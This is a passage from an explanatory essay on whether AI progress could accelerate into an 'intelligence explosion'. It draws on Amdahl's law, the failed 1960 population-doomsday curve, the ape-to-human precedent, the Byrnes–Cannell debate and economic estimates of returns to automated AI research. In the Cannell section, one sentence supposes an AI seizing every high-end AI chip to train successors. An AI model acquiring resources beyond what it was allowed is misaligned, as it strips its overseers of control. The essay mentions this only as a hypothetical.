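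rwallace used a general version of the law to explain why breakthroughs so rarely disturb the curve of capability. A new algorithm may make one task enormously easier, but if that task is only 5 percent of what people are trying to do, the overall gain is 5 percent. A commenter called Jordan, who worked in applied mathematics, objected that the field was full of breakthroughs that covered the major part of a problem. rwallace replied that the pattern is fractal, since every such problem is a 5 percent share of some bigger one. Jordan answered that anybody can invent a bigger problem after the fact, and that this only moves the goalposts, because the original problem has still been solved.

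Jordan is right when the task is fixed in advance. Factoring a large number depends almost entirely on the algorithm, and a bank whose cipher fails is harmed even if factoring is a small part of espionage. rwallace's reply works better for very broad measures, such as the output of an economy, in which few tasks have a large share. But rwallace gives no reason why the share should be 5 percent instead of 50 or 95, and the table shows how much the result depends on it. Amdahl's law also assumes that the job stays the same. John Gustafson pointed out in 1988 that people with faster computers usually take on bigger problems, in which the part that can't be divided is often a smaller share of the work.

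### World population

World population is the best documented case of growth that accelerated for centuries and then stopped accelerating. *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960) gave the most famous formula for this growth. Von Foerster and his colleagues knew that the logistic curve fitted fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in dishes, which compete for limited food, so each extra one makes life harder for the rest. But humans can talk to each other and cooperate, so the paper suggested that a larger human population might make life easier for its members, and therefore grow at a higher percentage rate.

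They collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, and the best fit was

*N* = 179 billion / (2026.87 − *t*)^0.99

where *t* is the year. The exponent is so close to 1 that the curve is practically a hyperbola, which doubles each time the remaining time halves. It reaches infinity late in 2026, and the authors chose Friday 13 November, which was von Foerster's birthday. They did not expect famine, because technology had always kept up with numbers before. Instead, they wrote, people would be "squeezed to death".

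Von Foerster and colleagues gave the date a margin of error of five and a half years, which was far too confident. According to Physics of Risk's *End of the world in 2026?*, a curve that reaches infinity around 2100 also fits reasonably well with an exponent of 1.17. Extrapolating backwards should have raised doubts too, since the formula puts the first human 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

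The economist Michael Kremer supplied a mechanism in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). Suppose that everybody has the same chance of coming up with a useful idea, and that everybody else can use the idea without using it up. Twice as many people then have twice as many ideas a year, so technology improves at a percentage rate proportional to the population. Suppose also, following Thomas Malthus, that families turn better technology into more children until food per head is back where it was. Population then grows at the same rate as technology, up to a constant factor, and we get

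d*N*/d*t* = *cN*²

whose solution is a hyperbola. More people have more ideas, and more ideas feed more people.

Kremer also compared regions that had been isolated from each other, which gave him evidence independent of the shape of the curve. When the ice sheets melted about 12,000 years ago, rising seas cut the world's peoples off from each other. By 1500 Europe, Asia and Africa, which together formed the largest region, had the most advanced technology and by far the densest population. The Americas came next, and Australia was well behind. The people of Flinders Island, a small island near Tasmania, had died out. This is what the mechanism predicts, although the regions also differed in climate and in the animals and plants available for farming.

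The next table compares the formula of 1960 with what happened. Populations are for the start of each year, in billions.

| Year | Population, formula | Population, actual | Yearly growth, formula | Yearly growth, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 1.6% | 2.1% |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| 1994 | 5.6 | 5.6 | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 | 5.9% | 1.3% |
| 2025 | 96 | 8.2 | 53% | 0.9% |

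The formula did better in the 1970s and 1980s than many demographers' projections, and IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) dates the point at which population fell behind it to about 1993. But the growth rate had peaked in the early 1960s, as the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen points out in UA.News' *November 13 marked the date of humanity’s collapse predicted by von Foerster*, so the acceleration had ended thirty years before that point. In 1980 the population was still larger than the formula predicted but was already growing more slowly than predicted, so anyone who checked only the total would have noticed the change decades late.

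### Why population stopped accelerating

If food or other resources had run short, death rates should have risen, but they fell. Food per head grew by about a third after 1961, and life expectancy is still rising in most places. Population growth slowed because women had fewer children. The average was about five in the early 1960s, and IISD gives 3.3 for 1990 and 2.3 for 2024. The birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level. Von Foerster and his colleagues had recommended halving it as the remedy, but they thought this would be extraordinarily difficult and mentioned legislation and heavy taxes on large families. China and India used coercion, but most countries lowered their birth rates without it.

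Kremer's loop stopped working when parents no longer turned extra output into more children and became richer instead. People kept having ideas, and the ideas kept raising output. Kremer's full model allows for this, since population growth in it falls once incomes are high enough. Economists still don't agree on what caused the fall in fertility. Qazinform's *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time* describes a 2026 paper by Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick, who found that none of the explanations they examined (housing costs, economic uncertainty, social norms and smartphones) could account for such a large and widespread fall. They speculate that modern life makes big families more expensive and childlessness easier. If so, cost plays a part, but in a very different way from the food shortage Malthus had in mind.

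Population could not have kept following the hyperbola even if people had wanted as many children as possible. The Hutterites, a religious community in North America who had very large families and good health, were among the fastest-growing populations on record, at about 4 percent a year. The hyperbolic formula requires faster growth than that from 2002 onwards. Growth at the Hutterites' rate from then on would have produced about 20 billion people by now, but it would have been exponential, so the population would never become infinite at a finite date. Yakovenko (2025) makes a similar argument from the human lifespan in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*. The time scale of hyperbolic growth keeps shrinking, and he expects the pattern to break down when that time becomes comparable to a single life.

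Forecasters still disagree about how high the world's population will go, even though its growth rate has fallen to well under half its peak. *UN projects world population to peak within this century* (2024) gives a maximum of about 10.3 billion people in the mid-2080s. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect about nine billion around 2056. Yakovenko fits a symmetrical peak of 8.23 billion in 2030, followed by a fall to 5.8 billion by 2062. The current UN estimate, about 8.3 billion according to dpa-AFX's *Die Weltbevölkerung wächst*, is already above his peak, though he used World Bank figures, which run slightly lower. A fall of nearly 30 percent in 32 years would also take a catastrophe, which his equation doesn't include.

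Simple rules for estimating the ceiling do no better. World population grew by the largest number of people per year around 1990, when it stood at 5.3 billion. Its growth was never logistic, because its percentage rate rose for centuries. A logistic curve has its largest yearly gain at half its ceiling, which would put the ceiling at 10.6 billion, close to the UN's figure. Applying the same limiting factor to hyperbolic growth gives d*N*/d*t* = *cN*²(1 − *N*/*K*), which leads to two estimates that world population has already passed. The largest yearly gain comes at two thirds of the ceiling, which implies a ceiling of 8.0 billion. The highest percentage rate comes at half the ceiling, and it occurred at about 3.2 billion people, which implies a ceiling of about 6.4 billion.

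### New accelerations after old ones

The end of one acceleration does not rule out another. Hanson argued in *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000) that the human economy grew at a roughly steady rate for a very long time, then switched to a much faster steady rate, rather than following a single accelerating curve. In a 2008 article he put the doubling time at about 250,000 years among hunters, 900 years among farmers and 15 years in the industrial world. Farming sped growth up by a factor of about 280, and industry by a factor of 60. Another speedup of similar size would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months.

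In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), David Roodman fitted a single accelerating curve to estimates of world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019. His model includes random shocks that affect all later growth, so it gives a range of possible futures, and in the median one output becomes infinite in 2047. Roodman took this as a sign that the economy is less stable than a century or two of steady growth suggests, rather than as a literal prediction. He also showed that output in a model of this kind can collapse instead of exploding if production uses up natural resources.

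Both accounts depend on figures that nobody recorded at the time. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel argued that the ancient estimates are too unreliable to distinguish a smooth acceleration from a few separate jumps, such as the adoption of farming and the Industrial Revolution. The range of the estimates supports him. Published figures for world population run from 1 to 10 million in 10,000 BCE and from 170 to 400 million in the year 1. Depending on which figures we choose, population doubled every 1,200 years or every 2,400 years over that period. Estimates of ancient output are even less reliable, because they multiply the population estimate by a guess at the average income.

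Yakovenko's fit of the population data falls between the two accounts. He assumes that knowledge sets the growth rate of population, and that knowledge grows in proportion both to itself and to the number of people. The two equations combine into

(1/*N*) d*N*/d*t* = 1/*T* + *N*/*C*

so the percentage growth rate is a constant plus a part that rises with population. Growth is nearly exponential while *N* is small and nearly hyperbolic once it is large. With *T* at 2,800 years, one such curve fits from 10,000 BCE to about 1700, and on its own it would have given about 0.8 billion people today. Around 1700 growth became about four times as fast, which Yakovenko attributes to industry and fossil fuels, and a new curve took over that was heading for infinity in 2030. So there is acceleration within each period and a jump between them. But the early part rests on the same sort of ancient estimates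 that Garfinkel distrusts.

The modern data are much better, and they favour jumps over one smooth curve. World output grew by about 5 percent a year in the 1960s and about 3 percent in recent decades, but growth should have sped up if output were on a curve that reaches infinity in the 2040s. Hanson's account fits a steady or slowing rate between jumps, but it would fit almost any other rate too. Two changes of mode are also too few to predict when a third might come or how large it would be. They do show that growth can become much faster after thousands of years of slow growth. Kremer's loop will not restart by itself while richer societies have fewer children, so a new acceleration would probably need a source of ideas other than population growth.

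### Looking for the limit in advance

Every process has some limit, so "it can't go on forever" is not a useful forecast. Anyone who claims that an acceleration will stop should name the limit, estimate how far away it is, and describe what we would observe as it came closer.

| Limit | What growth does | How to estimate the distance | Sign that it is close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling on the level | flattens out | compare the present level with the best that the method, or physics, allows | doublings take longer although effort grows as fast as before |
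| Floor on generation time | becomes a faster exponential | add up the steps that cannot get shorter | trips round the loop stop getting shorter |
| Part that does not improve | speeds up by a limited factor | measure that part's share of the time | its share keeps rising |
| Broken link in the loop | stops accelerating, and may slow down | look at the places where the process has gone furthest | gains there no longer lead to more effort |

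When one part of a process does not improve, its share of the total time grows as the rest gets faster. A part that takes 5 percent of the time at the start takes 34 percent once everything else runs ten times as fast, and 84 percent once everything else runs a hundred times as fast. By then the whole process is within a fifth of its maximum speed. Managers can see the growing share in their schedules long before the slowdown appears in a graph of progress.

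A broken link is easier to miss because it doesn't depend on how much room is left. In 1960 people argued about whether food or space would run out first, and both limits looked several decades away. The better evidence was in the countries that had become rich earliest. French families had been getting smaller since about 1800, and by the 1930s several countries in western Europe had too few births to replace their populations. The baby boom after the Second World War hid this trend for about twenty years, the period when von Foerster and his colleagues collected their last data points.

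## The jump from apes to humans as a precedent

New ideas could speed up population growth only because one lineage of apes had begun to collect them. That lineage is the only exception rwallace admitted to the curve of capability. Its brains grew about threefold (1.6 doublings) in five or six million years, and rwallace guessed that their design had improved by a percentage, not an order of magnitude. Under the rule, those changes should have produced a slightly cleverer ape, but they produced a species that built farms, cities and spacecraft.

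The size of the jump depends on the scale used to measure it. There are roughly a quarter of a million chimpanzees and 8.3 billion people, a difference of 15 doublings. But 1 to 10 million people were alive in 10,000 BCE, so only two to five of those doublings came before farming, and the other ten to thirteen came afterward, while brains stayed about the same size.

### A missing ability

rwallace's explanation was that the chimpanzee was lopsided. In perception, movement and social reasoning it outdid anything engineers had built by 2010, yet chimpanzees trained in sign language could not parse a sentence as well as the text games on a 1980s home computer. Evolution then supplied the one missing ability, symbolic thought, and everything else in the brain became far more useful. Amdahl's law allows for this, provided the missing ability was what had held up nearly everything else.

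rwallace gave two reasons why AI would not repeat the jump. Researchers had neglected no important area of computing, so no missing part was waiting for someone to plug it in. Engineers also copy each other, whereas dolphins could not borrow the apes' new genes, so no single project should get far ahead.

Later events have counted against the claim about neglect. In *Foom & Doom 1*, an essay from June 2025, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes points out that deep learning, the basis of nearly all current AI, was a backwater as recently as 2012. Some people were working on it, but the field badly underrated it. Computers in 2010 were also poor at ordinary language, though they were good with formal symbols. Computing had been lopsided after all, and large language models, which learn to predict text, filled the gap in about five years, going from nothing in 2018 to GPT-4 in 2023.

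The argument from copying has held up better, since OpenAI's rivals had models comparable to GPT-4 within about a year. But copying limits only the lead of one project, and it may well speed up the whole field. Copying also takes time, and a three-month lead that means little if capability doubles every two years becomes a factor of about 8,000 if it doubles every week.

### Whether there are more jumps to come

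Yudkowsky answered rwallace that chimpanzees were complete designs, well suited to their environment, and that only a species that has filled the gap in their abilities can see it. He saw no evidence that the jump from apes to humans was the only one of its kind, and suggested that rewriting one's own code might be another. A commenter called XiXiDu replied that nobody had shown there was another jump. Both were right, so the number of jumps still ahead is unknown.

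In his 2013 paper, Yudkowsky drew a more useful argument from the fossil record. The human brain uses about 20 percent of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets it do the same thinking on 19 percent. If extra thinking were worth little, natural selection should shrink the brain and free that energy for other uses, such as the immune system. Our ancestors' brains grew instead, so better mental algorithms must have made additional brain tissue more valuable, just as cheaper lighting can raise spending on light. The evolution from *Australopithecus* to modern humans also didn't require a brain a hundred times larger, as it might have if every step in intelligence needed exponentially more brain tissue.

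The jump from apes to humans is good evidence against a universal rule that capability can't grow faster than the logarithm of effort, but we can't calculate the returns from it. Yudkowsky concedes that we can learn very little from the evolutionary record about what a bigger brain achieves with the same algorithms. Natural selection also favors traits that lead to more surviving children, whether or not they improve thinking, and a bigger brain may have become a net advantage because there was more to learn from other people.

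### What is different about human brains

Comparative neuroscience has mostly found that the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain. Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues count neurons by dissolving brain tissue and counting the cell nuclei. They found that humans have about 86 billion neurons, 16 billion of them in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, which is roughly what they would expect for a primate brain of that size. The other great apes have 6 to 9 billion neurons in the cortex. An African elephant has three times as many neurons as a person in total, but fewer than 6 billion in its cortex.

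However, a large cortex is not enough to produce technology. By one count, the long-finned pilot whale, a species of dolphin, has 37 billion cortical neurons, more than twice the human number, but no technology. It also has no hands and lives in water, where it cannot light a fire.

Differences in wiring have also turned out to be matters of degree. In early scans, the arcuate fasciculus, a bundle of nerve fibres that links areas important for language, reached much further into the temporal lobe in humans than in chimpanzees. More detailed scans published in 2025 found the same connection in chimpanzees, only weaker. Nobody has found a new brain structure for handling symbols, and some psychologists now think that a general increase in how much information the brain can handle explains more than any single new faculty. This fits rwallace's numbers but weakens the idea that apes lack one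 particular part that humans have.

### Shared knowledge

Several of rwallace's critics thought the explanation for the jump lay outside individual brains. Perplexed credited language and the culture it made possible, and another commenter, Will_Sawin, credited the efficient sharing of knowledge. Vinding (2020) makes this central to *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, arguing that humans went from having no symbolic language or cumulative innovation to having both, a change that can happen only once.

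Experiments support a large part of this. In 2007 Esther Herrmann and her colleagues gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees and 105 children aged two and a half. Both groups got about 68 percent right on problems about space, quantity and cause. On social tasks, such as learning a solution by watching someone, the children scored 74 percent and the chimpanzees scored 36 percent. In 2012 Lewis Dean and his colleagues gave children and chimpanzees a puzzle box with three stages, each building on the last. The children taught and copied each other, and at least two children reached the final stage in five of eight groups. Only one of 33 chimpanzees reached it.

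Chimpanzees, like humans, can learn skills from others that they fail to invent themselves. In a study published in 2024, 66 chimpanzees at a Zambian sanctuary failed for three months to work out how to get peanuts from a machine. After researchers trained two of their companions, 14 learned how to do it. But chimpanzees do not seem to keep building new skills on old ones for very long.

A small difference in learning could still have had enormous effects. The essay *We don’t understand what happened with culture enough* describes culture as a second evolutionary search, running on human brains, that began when ideas started to reproduce faster than they died out. If 100 people know a technique and each passes it on to an average of 0.95 people in the next generation, it will almost certainly have disappeared after 100 generations. If the average is 1.05, about 13,000 people will know it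 by then. A slight improvement in memory or patience could raise a species' average from below one to above one without any unusual change in the trend of brain size.

Stone tools suggest that culture started accumulating late. Jonathan Paige and Charles Perreault (2024) counted the steps needed to make tools from the past 3.3 million years. Until about 600,000 years ago, no method took more than seven steps, hardly more than apes and untrained people manage. After that, some took as many as 18. Most of the growth in brain size had happened by then. Wood and hides rarely survive, so culture may have started accumulating earlier than the stone tools suggest.

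If sharing knowledge explains most of the jump from apes to humans, AI cannot gain as much from it again, because AI systems learn from humanity's written record from the start. Yudkowsky took this objection seriously and answered that humans might be only 1 percent of the way past the threshold for sharing knowledge. People pass on skills slowly and badly, whereas AIs could copy a complete skill from one to another. But he recognised that going from no sharing to a little may matter much more than going from a little to perfect sharing. He then asked why, in that case, so much followed the printing press, which only improved on speech and writing. The question is fair, but the Industrial Revolution came three centuries after Gutenberg and had other causes.

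The jump may also have happened because evolution selected for better culture only late in the process, so that easy improvements went unused for millions of years and then arrived together. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* imagines breeding monkeys for progress towards a technological civilisation, and asks whether they would advance more smoothly than our ancestors did. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who has long argued for gradual progress, would expect them to, but the essay leans slightly towards the view that they would not. If Christiano is right, a human-style jump is less likely in AI, because AI companies look for useful abilities at every stage, which makes them more like the breeder than like nature.

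### Minds that run faster

Jordan, the applied mathematician who had objected to rwallace's use of Amdahl's law, proposed a different one-off gain. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, so a human mind copied onto a computer might run thousands or millions of times faster. Jordan argued that even without self-improvement, a very clever person sped up a million times would be as good as a foom.

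rwallace accepted a factor of thousands as an eventual possibility but expected the first copies to be full of errors and much slower than the originals. Jordan answered that researchers could remove the errors on small animals first. Detailed copies of human brains would then follow, and once engineers learned which details they could leave out, speeds could rise by orders of magnitude within a year.

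Speed is the best reply to rwallace's claim that nothing is missing any more, because brains plainly lack it. Yudkowsky calculated that a conversation running non-stop for the past 150,000 years would contain about a trillion remarks, while a 2013 processor performs a hundred trillion sequential steps in a day. But he did not think that speed alone would make a superintelligence, and researchers who think faster still have to wait for their experiments. The gain may also come in stages, since language models already write far faster than people but remain worse at other things.

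### What a sample of one can support

The human case shows that a modest change in brains can eventually have immense effects, so rwallace's rule has exceptions. It doesn't show how often such changes occur, because anyone who wonders about the jump belongs to a species that made it, whether such jumps happen on one planet in ten or one in a billion. The first species to make the jump may also prevent others from following, so seeing only one such species is weak evidence that no further thresholds exist.

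We can learn even less about speed from this case. Brain size doubled about every three and a half million years, and anatomically modern humans then lived for some 300,000 years before most of the growth in their numbers. That pace is fast for evolution but very slow for a technology company. Nobody has a sound way to convert evolutionary timescales into technological ones, so the precedent cannot support a forecast of either days or decades.

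### Byrnes and Cannell

Byrnes makes the most developed recent version of the argument from this precedent. He expects the AI that surpasses people to come from a different and much more efficient learning method, which nobody has discovered yet. His evidence that such a method exists is the human cortex, which he describes as about 100 million similar units running more or less one learning algorithm. The instructions for it fit in a fairly small genome, evolution changed little after the split from chimpanzees, and people with the same brain design went on to invent farming, science and rockets.

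Byrnes infers from this that such an AI would look unimpressive until it was nearly finished. He guesses that getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence would take at most 30 person-years of research and two calendar years, even without self-improvement. He argues that language models become useful early because they acquire human knowledge by imitating text. The new kind of AI would have to work everything out for itself, as AlphaZero did when it learned Go by playing against itself, and whatever brought it to human level would also take it beyond that level.

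Jacob Cannell, an engineer who has worked on neuroscience and graphics chips, argues by contrast in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* that the brain is close to a Pareto frontier, where a design can improve in one respect only by getting worse in another. He estimates that the brain performs about 10^14 synaptic operations a second on 10 watts. Making it a million times more efficient would leave about one electronvolt per operation, which he considers too little for reliable ordinary computing. Evolution also found similar neural solutions in many separate lineages, so he doubts that a vastly better one remains to be found, and he expects largely smooth progress.

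Cannell and Byrnes differ most measurably on how much computing it takes to train a human-level AI. Cannell estimates 10^24 to 10^26 operations. Byrnes expects about 2 × 10^22, which is a thousandth of what GPT-4 took and 50 to 5,000 times less than Cannell's estimate. On Cannell's figures, an AI that seized every high-end AI chip of the GPT-4 era could train at most about three successors in a week, if each needed ten times as much computing as the last. On Byrnes's figure, tens of thousands of groups could train a human-level AI.

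Cannell's case is stronger on energy than on algorithms. Efficient neurons can run a wasteful program, and if many lineages share the same solutions but only one builds rockets, similar designs can clearly have very different effects. Byrnes's argument also has a gap, because if evolution changed so little after humans and chimpanzees split, chimpanzees must have nearly the same algorithm, yet they don't build rockets. Either the last small changes mattered enormously, which would help Byrnes, or culture explains most of the difference, which would make the cortex weaker evidence of a hidden method that is so powerful by itself.

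A commenter on Byrnes's essay also questioned the AlphaZero comparison. Computers took many years to pass through the human range at Go, and the commenter estimated that going from the level of a skilled player to far above the best would take 30 to 300 times as much computing power. Early versions of a new method would probably be inefficient, run on huge clusters and borrow from language models, all of which would make the jump more gradual. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* adds that a successor would very likely still use neural networks and probably deep learning, so it may be less of a break than the word "paradigm" suggests.

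Events since 2025 are some evidence against Byrnes's view. In February 2026 he told Liron, in *Interview with Steven Byrnes on His Mainline Takeoff*, that he supposed he was surprised by how much language models could do. He had stopped saying they would "plateau", but he still expected them to struggle in areas no human had explored.

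## Whether AI research could feed its own acceleration

Byrnes's forecast depends on a learning method that nobody has found yet, but most recent arguments for accelerating AI progress don't. They assume that AI systems will take over the work that researchers at AI companies now do, and that the usual kinds of improvements will then come fast enough to outpace the growing difficulty of finding new ones. Whether that would happen depends mostly on the returns parameter, which researchers have tried to estimate.

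### Three loops

Forethought distinguishes three feedback loops through which AI could help produce better AI. They differ in how much they involve the physical world, and so in how long each cycle takes. The last column gives the essay's rough odds that each loop would accelerate by itself if AI did all the work and regulation and war didn't interfere.

| Loop | Work that AI takes over | Main delay | Odds of acceleration |
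|---|---|---|---|
| Software | research at AI companies on algorithms, data and training | about three months to train a new leading model | 50% |
| Chip technology | research and design at firms such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML | many months to adapt factories and print new chips | 65% |
| Chip production | mining, construction and running the factories | years to build a factory | 80% |

The feedback loops most likely to accelerate are also the slowest. In chip production, twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, which gives a returns parameter of one. Better robots push the parameter above one, as long as raw materials don't get much harder to extract. In chip technology, each doubling of research has historically brought about five doublings of computing power per dollar, though part of that research effort consisted of equipment and experiments that thinking alone can't replace.

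Forethought expects AI companies to automate software first, because they own the data and can watch their own staff at work. Chip technology would be harder to automate, because much of the knowledge passes from master to apprentice in other companies and testing it takes physical experiments. The loops would also add to one another, so the odds rise to 75 percent with software and chip technology together, and to 90 percent with all three. These figures are judgements rather than calculations, but they suggest that progress could still accelerate even if the software loop were weak.

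### Returns to software research

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, examines the software loop in the most detail. They suppose that AI can do every task in software research while the stock of chips stays fixed. Training a leading model takes far more computing power than running one copy, so the chips that trained it could run hundreds of thousands of copies, and within a few years they could run millions. With human researchers, software efficiency was doubling about every six months. They guess that this AI workforce might cut the doubling time to a month or two, and then ask whether later doublings would take more time or less.

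Efficiency here means how much less computing power a newer program needs to match an older one. In image recognition, the computing power needed to run a program fell 18-fold between 2012 and 2017, and the power needed to train one fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. Both figures imply that efficiency doubled roughly every 15 months. Language models improved faster, and the research group Epoch AI estimated that their training efficiency doubled every eight months from 2012 to 2023, with a range of 5 to 14 months. Another analysis found that the price of running a model of given quality had halved every 3.6 months since late 2021, but cheaper chips and thinner profit margins explain some of that. The six-month figure is about midway between these two estimates for language models.

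Estimating the returns to effort from efficiency gains also requires knowing how fast effort grew. Epoch AI measured effort by the number of researchers in each field.

| Field | Returns parameter |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 (range 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Data needed to train game-playing programs | 1.6 |
| Programs that solve satisfiability problems | 3.5 |
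| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

The last row is the least reliable. The median algorithm became 28 percent more efficient each year on large problems, while programming jobs and computer science degrees in the United States grew by roughly 7 percent a year, which gives a ratio of about four. But most programmers do not invent algorithms, and nearly half the algorithm families in the sample had hardly improved.

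Eth and Davidson then make three adjustments. Counting better ways of using a trained model, as well as better training, might double the estimate. Counting improvements that let AI do new things, rather than do old things more efficiently, might double it again, giving a range of about 1 to 4. The third adjustment lowers the range to between 0.5 and 2 for a fixed stock of chips, because some of the past progress came from researchers having ever more computing power for experiments. They conclude that a self-sustaining acceleration is "at least decently likely", without much confidence either way.

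The adjustment for chips could reverse the answer by itself. If growing computing power accounts for half the progress in image recognition, the returns to researchers fall from 1.4 to 0.7, below the threshold of one needed for acceleration.

In the closed loop described earlier, each doubling of software takes 2^(1/*a* − 1) times as long as the last, where *a* is the returns parameter. That factor is 1.35 when *a* is 0.7 and 0.89 when *a* is 1.2. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a month.

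| Doubling of software | Days taken, returns of 0.7 | Days taken, returns of 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 30 | 30 |
| 2nd | 41 | 27 |
| 3rd | 55 | 24 |
| 4th | 74 | 21 |
| 5th | 100 | 19 |
| 10th | 440 | 11 |
| Total for ten doublings | 4.5 years | about 6 months |

For the first few months, the two scenarios would be hard to tell apart. Even the slower one improves software 32-fold in ten months, although the next 32-fold improvement takes more than three and a half years. Mathematically, the faster one would reach infinity after about nine months.

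### Experiments that need chips

AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas. If the number of automated researchers grows a thousandfold while the number of chips stays the same, each researcher can run a thousandth as many experiments. How much this slows them down depends on how well thought can replace experiments.

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input, such as labour, can replace another, such as chips. If it is above one, the inputs are substitutes, and enough of one can make up for a shortage of the other. If it is below one, they are complements, and the scarce input caps output however much of the other is added. The next table shows the research output from a fixed stock of chips as labour grows, using economists' standard formula with equal weight on both inputs.

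| Research labour | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 2.0 | 100 | 2,550 |

With an elasticity of 0.5, an unlimited number of brilliant AI researchers could at most double the pace of progress. Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers a milder case, equivalent to an elasticity of 0.83, in which the limit is about 30 times the original pace. That limit rules out endless acceleration, but software that had been doubling every six months would still double every six days on reaching it, at least until the remaining improvements became much harder to find.

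Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between computing power and researchers from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period computing power became far cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If the two are good substitutes, companies should have responded by buying much more computing power per employee. They did, and the estimate was 2.58, well above one.

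Whitfill and Wu then changed one assumption and counted experiments near the size of the leading models instead of raw computing power. As those models grow, researchers may need larger experiments to learn anything about them. The price of one such experiment had risen faster than wages, yet companies kept shifting their spending towards experiments, which suggests that they could not do without them. The estimated elasticity was now −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra thought achieves nothing without extra experiments.

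The same 27 yearly observations therefore support opposite conclusions. The higher figure is somewhat doubtful, because adding the size of the leading models to the calculation should not have changed it if raw computing power were the right measure. But the data behind the lower figure are worse. Whitfill and Wu had no record of the computing power used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of that used for training. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a later estimate for OpenAI in 2024 put experiments at 90 percent of research and development computing and final training runs at 10 percent, a ratio 27 times higher. A constant error in this ratio would not affect the elasticity, but if the ratio changed over the decade, the lower figure could be badly wrong, as Whitfill and Wu acknowledge.

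Eth and Davidson anticipated the objection about experiments and gave several answers. One is that more efficient software reduces the compute each experiment needs. If researchers could train a model the size of GPT-3 on a laptop, anyone with a laptop could experiment on models of that size. This answer works for experiments of a fixed size but not for those near the frontier, because the same efficiency gain also makes the leading models more powerful, and the number of frontier-sized experiments stays the same.

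A better answer is that researchers can learn from small experiments. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models that used less than a thousandth of its computing power. Whitfill and Wu point out that such a fixed advantage does not change the conditions for an explosion, so AI researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating. They might do that, and they could also catch bugs before a run starts, stop a run once its result is clear, or work on prompting and other methods that need few chips.

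History offers some support for the optimists. Computing power per researcher has changed by orders of magnitude. If the elasticity of substitution between the two were very low, one of them should have become nearly worthless without more of the other, yet AI companies kept buying computing power and hiring researchers. The argument is weaker if only frontier-sized experiments count, because those experiments grew along with the supply of chips.

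Another reason to expect a fixed stock of chips to slow progress is that some of the best ideas may have worked only because more powerful machines had just arrived. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites evidence that algorithmic progress has been faster at large scales, about 2.5-fold a year for leading models compared with 1.5-fold for small ones. But perhaps researchers developed ideas for large machines because they expected to have them, and would have found others if they had only had small ones. Nobody has tested this at the frontier, because no leading company has had to work for years with a fixed stock of chips.

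### Time and teamwork

Training takes time as well as chips. Eth and Davidson suggest that companies could use part of each efficiency gain to train faster. If training becomes 30 times as efficient, a company could train a model with ten times the effective computing power in a third of the time, so a two-month run would take about three weeks. Training time would keep falling if every gain were split this way, so they expect it to delay an explosion, not prevent one. Training time is the generation time in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, where Ord expects the acceleration to end when that time stops shrinking.

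Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that even with plenty of chips, a team can usefully do only so much research in parallel at any given time. For example, however many engineers join a robot factory, they cannot double its productivity in the next ten minutes, because they have to design, install and test improvements in order. Better tools raise this limit, and AI agents that share code and memories could raise it a lot, but somebody has to develop those tools first.

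In Trammell's model, a returns parameter above one is necessary for an explosion but not always enough. If the methods for dividing up work improve as fast as the research workforce grows, the usual result holds and a parameter above one is enough. If they improve more slowly than that but faster than the technology itself, the explosion comes later. If they improve only fast enough to support exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it climb indefinitely. Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same research problem and measuring the group size at which the extra agents begin to repeat each other's work, which would cost much less than finding out at full scale.

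### What scaling laws imply

Fixing the stock of chips also removes the other main source of AI progress, which is training with more computing power. Scaling laws describe the gains from this source. A language model learns by predicting text, and its "loss" measures how badly it predicts. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and his colleagues at OpenAI found that the loss falls as about the 0.05th power of computing power. Ten times the computing power lowers the loss by 11 percent, and halving the loss takes about a million times as much computing power.

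On that scale the returns are a power law, but an extremely weak one. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, looks more encouraging. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates that each doubling of the computing power used for training adds about 4.5 points, and the relation has stayed close to a straight line on a semi-log plot over many orders of magnitude. So the index follows rwallace's rule in its original form. Taking the exponential of the score, as when converting Elo points to odds, gives a power law with an exponent of 6.5 instead. The argument therefore depends on how much capability a point represents.

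A slow, steady fall in errors can be worth a great deal. Suppose a task has 100 steps, and one mistake ruins it.

| Chance of a mistake per step | Tasks of 100 steps completed | Steps in a task completed half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 13% | 34 |
| 1% | 37% | 69 |
| 0.5% | 61% | 138 |
| 0.25% | 78% | 277 |

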